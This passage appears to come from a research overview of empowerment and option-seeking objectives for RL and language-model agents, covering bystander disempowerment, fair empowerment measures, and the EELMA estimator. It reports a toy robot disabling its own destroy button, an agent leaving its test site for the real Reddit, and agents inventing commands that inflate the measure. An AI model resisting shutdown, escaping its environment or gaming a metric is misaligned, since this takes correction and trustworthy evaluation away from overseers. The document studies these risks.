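| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
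|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants got in the bystander's way. In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. This counts as a loss for the bystander because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident.

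The assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze it, because their estimates already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Assistants that could do more therefore didn't always cause more harm, and the choice of objective made the most difference for the assistants with the most abilities.

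The estimate is cruder than the definition. The program tries each possible first move, lets everyone move randomly for the other two steps, and records where the person ends up. The estimate therefore measures how much room the person has to move, but not how a trained assistant would respond to the person's next few actions.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy, *joint empowerment*, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts with a key that an agent had to collect before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, an unusually high rate compared with 27% to 56% in the random layouts without keys. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the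 user's reward fell and the bystander's rose.

None of these assistants maximises its own control. An assistant that stays on the bystander's goal does so only because this raises the user's score. The results are therefore better evidence about empowerment as a measure than about self-interested power-seeking. They show that an assistant trained to preserve one person's options can reduce another's. An agent trained to preserve only its own options would also ignore other people's, but Yang and colleagues didn't train one.

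### Human empowerment as the goal

Some people have proposed human empowerment as the main goal for a powerful AI. Their argument applies instrumental convergence to people's goals. If options help with almost any goal, an AI can help people by giving them more options and letting them choose. It doesn't need to learn exactly what they want, which is hard to learn and changes over time. On this view, a dangerous AI and a helpful one could have nearly the same design and differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximise.

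The main reply is that people value things other than options, and often want to use their options up. Someone who buys an expensive dinner or boards a submarine has fewer options for a while. An AI that maximised only a person's options would always oppose an assisted death, even if the person was terminally ill and chose it. In the video game *Lunar Lander*, researchers gave the pilot an assistant that was rewarded for the pilot's empowerment. When this reward was weighted too heavily, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover instead of landing.

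Supporters answer that these conflicts are mostly short-term. If the lander had limited fuel and the pilot had a life to return to, landing would preserve more options than hovering. An AI could also learn people's short-term wishes and rely on empowerment only for the long term. This resolves the lander example, but someone still has to decide where the long term begins. If the AI looked far enough ahead, it would nearly always prefer that people save money rather than spend it.

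Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals the person could attain, in the same spirit as POWER. Their formula is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. The sum covers all possible goals, and ζ, for which they suggest a value of 2, favours reliable options. Four goals that a person can attain for certain give 2 bits, while four goals with a 50% chance each give zero, the same as one certain goal.

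This measure takes human error into account. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay discounts the result by 1%. Under the formula, the person's discounted chance of getting the intended result is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking twice is slightly worse than asking once. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have no incentive to ask.

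They also combine people's power in a way that protects whoever has least. Suppose an assistant can give one person 3 bits and another zero, or give both 1.4 bits. Joint empowerment prefers the unequal split, 3 bits to 2.8. Heitzig and Potham instead use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum covers all people and a higher ξ means more aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, the equal split scores 0.4 and the unequal one −0.17.

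In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the robot can disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to use the buttons or depend on the robot too much. So self-preservation, one of the standard instrumental goals, can follow from concern for people's options. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. These are predictions from theory and toy models, which they have not yet tested in large environments.

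### Options that serve no goal

Another objection to human empowerment is that information about someone's actions can reach the future without giving that person any useful control. For example, a machine could encrypt a person's every keystroke and use the result to decide what happens to the world. The person's actions would greatly affect the outcome, but the person couldn't steer it.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make this objection precise. They define *goal revelation* as the mutual information between a person's goal and the states that follow. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. They prove that

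a floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment,

where individual power is Heitzig and Potham's measure and the floor rises with it. The reasoning is fairly simple. If people reliably attain their goals, and no outcome satisfies two goals, an observer can infer the goal from the outcome. And a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the outcome can't reveal more about the goal than those actions are able to convey.

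High empowerment does not guarantee either of the other two. In one example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to act. An assistant can give the person a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The assistant can instead make all four goals attainable, which gives only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore provides the switches and leaves every goal out of reach.

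High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a person has one of two goals, and the controls deliver the right outcome 90% of the time and an uninformative failure otherwise. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the controls so that each goal produces the other's outcome, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, without irrelevant switches or crossed wires. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 58% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 42%. Agreement by chance would be 2%, so the measures are clearly related, but an assistant that maximised one measure would often choose differently from an assistant that maximised another.

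A skill learner maximises the same kind of quantity as goal revelation, with its own skill code in place of the person's goal. Swapping the codes of two skills does no harm, because it doesn't matter which number makes the robot go left. When an assistant maximises this quantity for a person's goals, the labels matter a great deal, but the objective has the same value whether the controls work or always do the wrong thing.

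## What this means for pretraining agents, including language-model agents

Most researchers see training an agent for control without a task as *pretraining*. The agent first learns to control its environment, then receives a task reward and adapts, ideally much faster than an agent trained from scratch. For power-seeking, the agent's behaviour after it has adapted matters most, because that is when people would use it.

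Three things could carry over from the first stage to the second:

- *A repertoire of skills.* In the world with two pits, a hall and four rooms, a skill learner has eight skills. If a task pays for being in one particular room, the agent only has to find the skill that goes there.
- *A preference for states with many options.* An empowerment-maximising agent has learned to stand in the hall, and it might still go there when its task gives it no reason to.
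- *A representation of what the agent can control.* This is a compressed description of the world that keeps whatever the agent's actions can affect and drops the rest, such as the colour of the walls.

Only the preference would amount to power-seeking, and an agent can inherit the skills or the representation without it.

### Pretraining on empowerment in a grid

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, gave an agent this preference and then taught it a task. The agent could move in four directions on a grid or wait. The researchers computed the empowerment of every cell and used it as the agent's only reward. They then replaced this reward with one for reaching a goal cell and continued training the same policy. With the simpler learning algorithms, REINFORCE and actor-critic, they trained the agent separately for every possible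 goal, which took 835 runs per algorithm.

They first had to choose a horizon. Over 32 steps, empowerment was nearly the same across the grid and gave the agent little to learn from. Schneider and colleagues therefore add up the empowerment for every horizon, with less weight on the longer ones:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …,

where Eₙ is the empowerment over n steps and λ is 0.95. In the eight-state world, if the sum covers a great many horizons, the hall scores 59.6, the start 59.0, a room 57.6 and a pit zero. The agent then has a slight reason to prefer the hall and a very strong one to stay out of the pits.

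Pretraining helped most with the simplest algorithms. REINFORCE learned to reach its goals with less experience, both in the standard grid and in one where the agent sometimes veered to the side. Actor-critic gained less, and PPO, a more advanced algorithm, showed no clear gain. DQN, which learned from images as PPO did, improved faster and ended up performing better than it did without pretraining, though the difference was fairly small.

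Schneider and colleagues also pretrained an agent to exercise control over the next state rather than to seek options. When adapting with REINFORCE, this agent learned faster than one trained from scratch but more slowly than the option-seeking agent. A developer who cared only about learning speed would therefore have reason to choose the objective that produces option-seeking.

Schneider and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes the learning signal less noisy, which would explain why pretraining adds little to algorithms that already reduce noise. The agent's position may also matter. In an empty five-by-five grid, a randomly chosen cell is on average 2.4 moves from the middle and 4 from a corner, so an agent that walks to the middle first will tend to find an unknown goal sooner. Pretraining another agent with a reward only for standing in the middle would show how much of the benefit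 comes from position alone.

These experiments don't test whether option-seeking persists through later training. They measure how quickly the agent learns to reach a goal, but not what it does when several actions would serve the task equally well. The grid also has no irreversible moves, so the agent can't permanently lose options. In principle, enough training on the task will overwrite the preference for keeping options open wherever it conflicts with the task. The preference could persist where it doesn't affect performance, such as in choosing between two equally good routes, or in situations that never arise during the later training.

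### Keeping the representation and discarding the policy

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, by Mahsa Bastankhah and colleagues, is about the third thing that could carry over. They divide the world into what the agent can affect, what it can't affect but must account for, and what is irrelevant to its control. For a small drone, these might be its own position, the wind and the colour of the sky.

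Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one of the best sets of skills ignores the irrelevant part. Reacting to the colour of the sky can't produce a new kind of outcome, so the agent gains nothing by it. Other equally good sets might still react to it, so the researchers also have to assume that the agent learns the simplest set.

The classifier in the analysis takes the state where a skill began and a state the skill later reached, and compresses each separately. The description of the first state records what the agent can do from there, while the description of the second records only how the agent got there. Suppose chance decides whether a door is open or locked. The agent reaches the spot in front of the door the same way in both cases, so the second kind of description is identical, even though the open door gives the agent far more options. In a case like this, a developer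 who kept only the second description would discard the information an agent needs to seek options.

The researchers tested the idea on a point moving through a maze, a simulated ant, and images of a simulated kitchen. They added noise, in the form of random numbers or pixels that the agent couldn't influence. Their skill learner was METRA, which they treat as a mutual-information method because later work connected its objective to mutual information. Changing a real feature of the world altered the learned description about a thousand times as much as changing the noise did, or more.

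They then froze the description and trained a new agent on top of it with an ordinary task reward. In all three environments, this agent did much better than one that received the raw, noisy state.

The new agent inherits no policy, and therefore no habit of seeking options. It could still learn to seek them if its task made that worthwhile, and a representation that highlights what it can control might make this easier to learn. Bastankhah and colleagues measured rewards and sensitivity to noise, so their experiments don't test this. Still, of the three things that could carry over, the representation seems the least likely to transfer option-seeking.

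### More control does not ensure more usefulness

Pretraining for control makes sense only if control helps with tasks that nobody has specified yet. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove one version of this claim, their Theorem 4.3. An agent has learned a set of skills from a start state s₀. Someone then draws a random reward for every state, and the agent uses whichever skill earns the most. Its average reward J satisfies

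J(s₀) ≥ I(Z ; S₊ | S₀ = s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I is measured in natural units. In bits, the guarantee is about 0.34 for each bit of mutual information. The random rewards are independent and normally distributed, and they average zero. If all states count equally, the variance of each reward is equal to the number of states. This scaling keeps the results the same if someone relabels one state as two identical halves.

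Suppose we ignore travel time and an agent has two skills, each of which reliably leads to a different room. The skills have one bit of mutual information, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34. The true average is 0.80, whereas an agent with only one skill would average zero. With eight rooms and eight skills, the guarantee is 1.03 and the true average is 4.03. In their own examples, Ji and colleagues also find that the guarantee is most informative when the agent has firm control over a few outcomes.

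The agent in the theorem chooses a skill only once. A skill that ends in a pit counts as useful because the pit may have the highest reward, and there is no penalty for the tasks the agent can no longer do afterwards. The theorem therefore supports pretraining for a single task much better than pretraining for a series of tasks.

A higher guarantee also doesn't ensure a higher average reward. In Ji and colleagues' example, an empowerment-maximising agent prefers a state with two reliable exits to one with three exits that it reaches only 77% of the time. But with their random rewards, the agent averages 0.80 from the state with two exits and 0.95 from the state with three.

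The reward scaling accounts for this particular result, because it gives rewards a variance of 2 where there are two exits and 3 where there are three. If every reward has a variance of 1, the state with two exits is slightly better, averaging 0.56 against 0.55 for the state with three. The conclusion still holds if the three exits are slightly more reliable. With equal variances and an 80% chance of reaching its target, the agent averages 0.59 from the state with three exits, even though that state's empowerment is only 0.66 bits.

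The gap between control and usefulness can be much larger in a continuous world. Suppose all outcomes lie within a distance ε of one point, and the reward changes by at most one unit per metre. Ji and colleagues prove that the rewards of any two skills then differ by at most 2γε. With γ = 0.9, an agent that can reliably choose among 1,024 outcomes within a millimetre of that point has 9 bits of control, but its choice changes the reward by at most 0.0018.

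The theorem also assumes that the rewards favour no state in advance. If they vary less in some directions than in others, the guarantee shrinks with the variation in the least variable direction, and it can disappear altogether. Suppose an agent can go to any of eight rooms, and the reward is unknown but the same in every room. With γ = 0.9, the agent has 2.7 bits of control but gains nothing from them. Real tasks are rarely this extreme, but people care a lot about some outcomes, such as clean dishes, and don't care about most of the positions a robot's arm could take.

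*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes a similar practical problem in robots with many joints, where movements that are easy to tell apart may not be coherent or useful. It proposes having agents compete in games, which gives them a reason to learn useful movements, and using mutual information only to sort these movements into distinct skills.

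Success on later tasks is therefore a poor measure of option-seeking. An agent could seek options persistently and still do badly because those options don't matter to the task. Another could do well because it learned a good representation, without seeking options at all.

### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as commands to a web browser, and reads the results as text. Language models are also pretrained, but they learn to predict existing text. Their predictions don't change what comes next in that text, so this isn't training for control. Researchers can still measure how much control the finished agent exercises.

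Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method for this called EELMA. It estimates an agent's effective empowerment, defined here as the information that a single action carries about a later state when the current state is known:

E = average of log₂ [P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state)].

Suppose an agent at a login page types the correct password half the time and reaches the control panel only when it does. An observer who sees the page but not the password gives the agent a 50% chance of reaching the control panel. Seeing the correct password raises this to 100%, and the logarithm of the ratio is 1 bit. A wrong password is equally informative, so the average is also 1 bit.

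EELMA estimates this quantity from records of the agent's behaviour:

1. The agent works on many tasks, and the program saves what it reads and writes.
2. The program picks one moment from a run and a random later moment from the same run.
3. A text encoder turns the two observations and the action into lists of numbers. It learns to give similar numbers to different descriptions of the same situation.
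4. The program learns to pick the true later observation out of a batch that includes observations from other runs. It does this once with only the current observation and once with the action as well.
5. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate.

The calculation uses no task rewards, but the agent's goals still affect the result. If an agent always types the correct password, its action carries no information, so the estimate is zero even though this agent is more capable than one that succeeds half the time. Giving the agent different goals keeps its actions varied.

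The variety of goals creates a different problem, because an action can predict the future without causing it. Suppose an agent scrolls up before every search for a camera and down before every search for a printer. The scrolling doesn't affect which product page the agent opens later, but it does predict the page, so EELMA can count it as control.

Song and colleagues validated EELMA in two text-based games where they could also calculate empowerment by counting. In a five-by-five grid, an agent shut in by immovable boxes had very little empowerment. It had more when there was a way out, and more still when it could move the boxes. The other game was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between three rods and can't put a larger disc on a smaller one. EELMA's estimates for individual states closely matched the calculated values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

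They also reworded each state's description, so that "Rod B is empty" might become "Tower B remains unoccupied". Counting failed because it treats every new wording as a new state. In the grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting. EELMA was less reliable in the Tower of Hanoi, where in one comparison its average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, although the true figure was 0.295.

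### Capability, errors and a password

In the games, agents with higher estimated empowerment also did better at their tasks. When Song and colleagues stopped prompting the agents to reason step by step, estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, and performance also fell. Letting an agent remember its last few steps raised both estimated empowerment and performance.

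Song and colleagues then tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. Empowerment and performance were strongly correlated on three of the four sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Four models are very few for estimating a correlation. When they pooled results from all the sites, the correlation was 0.39, still higher than for measures based only on how varied an agent's behaviour is.

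The exceptions show how an agent can get a high estimate without useful control. On a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, larger models had higher empowerment in the airline tasks, but smaller models had higher empowerment in the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time. The smaller models made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted that variety as influence.

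Qwen2.5-32B had high empowerment on a copy of Reddit but did its tasks badly. In 43 of 106 runs it left the test site, most often for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", but also suggest that the model often confused the copy with the original. A monitor should flag an agent that leaves its test environment, because the agent gains access to much more of the world, but leaving doesn't show that the agent did so to gain that access.

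In the test most relevant to power-seeking, Song and colleagues turned off automatic login on a shop's management site, so the agent had to find and enter the administrator's username and password itself. An agent using GPT-4o with a short memory logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure partly reflects estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, which makes sense because a correct username is useless without the password.

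The method identified an important gain in access without prior information that passwords matter, which could be useful for monitoring. But the agent needed to log in to do its assigned task, and its instructions specified which page listed the passwords. A person doing the same job would have logged in too. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent seeks power.

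Song and colleagues used EELMA to measure existing agents, none of which they had trained to seek control. Most of the agents in the web and tool tests ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, which are far less capable than those of late 2026. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much control current agents exercise, and no evidence of what training a language model for control would produce.

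### Training language models without a task

No published work appears to train a language-model agent to maximise its own empowerment. Several projects come close, each with an important difference:

| Source | What the model learns to do | How it differs from training for its own control |
|---|---|---|
| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* | Increase a user's empowerment | The control belongs to the user |
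| *UpSkill* | Give different answers for different skill codes | The training also rewards correct answers |
| *Look Before You Leap* | Explore an environment | The reward is for coverage |

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that learns from an estimate of its user's empowerment, without a separate model of the user's preferences. If the assistant also gained access or resources, it would be because they helped the user, by that estimate.

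*UpSkill* is the most direct application of skill learning to language models. Its skill codes should lead the model to solve a problem in different ways, which raises the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. A program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones, so the training has a task throughout.

The closest example of task-free training is in *Look Before You Leap* (2026). In one version, the researchers removed the task goals and rewarded a language-model agent only for the number of exploration checkpoints it covered. In another, they mixed five parts task training with one part exploration. Looking around before starting a task consistently helped agents trained with exploration, but agents trained only on tasks gained little from it and often did worse.

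Rewarding coverage has different effects from rewarding control. An agent that maximises coverage loses reward if it enters a trap early, but it has no reason to avoid the trap once it has visited everything else. It also has no reason to keep a key after opening every door. These experiments measure success at tasks, so they don't show whether the agents came to prefer states with many options.

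Other recent work suggests this kind of training is still rare. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, found that even systems designed for exploration typically rely on people to define progress. It lists skill discovery without rewards as a possible future direction. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity, because they only vary their outputs at random and don't use the results to improve a model of their surroundings.

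In the publicised incidents of 2026, agents overstepped tasks that people had given them, and there is no sign that developers had trained them to maximise control. The incidents are therefore not evidence about task-agnostic objectives.

Song and colleagues consider training agents to maximize EELMA a promising next step, but they warn that such agents might exploit flaws in the measure or explore unsafely. The invented commands on τ-bench show one such flaw. An agent rewarded for its EELMA score could learn to trigger a different error message with every action.

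### What designers can choose

The choice of variables matters at least as much for a language-model agent as it did for the ant and the ball. Suppose developers train a skill learner in an office computer system. If the classifier's input includes the agent's permissions, the agent earns reward for skills that end with different permissions, including skills that acquire new ones. If the input is only the text of one document, permissions are useful only when they help the agent change that document. Leaving permissions out removes the direct reward for acquiring them, but it gives the agent no reason to leave them unchanged.

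*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) shows that an agent can have any amount of empowerment over a variable that carries no information about what it needs to know. For example, a robot might control a light switch but never find out whether a latch is closed. Csaky proposes counting a variable only if changing it would help the agent learn something relevant or would affect its task reward. That would rule out the light switch, and probably the error messages too. But someone has to specify what is relevant, so the objective is no longer fully task-agnostic.

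A short horizon gives an agent less reason to acquire things that pay off only later, such as a spare account or a store of computing time. It may also make pretraining less useful. In the grid experiments, the benefit of pretraining shrank as the horizon got shorter, and also when the horizon was too long. Using the discounted sum removes the need to find the best horizon, but it gives the agent a reason to value distant options as well as near ones. Developers who use it should therefore test for option-seeking over the whole period the sum covers.

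The most consequential choice is whether to reward potential empowerment. An agent that receives this reward learns to seek options by design. If the reward continues during adaptation, the agent will give up some task reward whenever the bonus for extra options is larger. With a bonus of 0.1 per bit, for example, an agent in the eight-state world would rather stand in the hall, with 3 bits, than enter a pit that gives up to 0.3 more task reward per step. Removing the bonus before adaptation, as Schneider and colleagues did, leaves only whatever preference survives in the policy. Keeping the representation but training a new policy removes that preference too. Constraints and human preferences can rule out particular harms during pretraining, but they don't show whether a general preference for options remains.

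Researchers could find out by offering the agent choices between actions that earn the same task reward but leave it with different options. In the eight-state world, the task could give the same reward for being in a particular room or in pit A after two steps. They could record how often the agent chooses the room before adaptation, at several points during it, and afterwards. They would need to compare the results with those from an agent trained only on the task and one pretrained for novelty.

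If the pretrained agent chose the room more often, it might prefer having options or only have a habit of walking towards the hall. Moving the pits to where the hall used to be would show which, provided the agent can see the change. An agent that prefers options would take a new route, while one with a habit would fall in. Researchers could let a language-model agent complete the same web task with either an ordinary account or an administrator's, then swap the names and positions of the two accounts and see which one it chooses.
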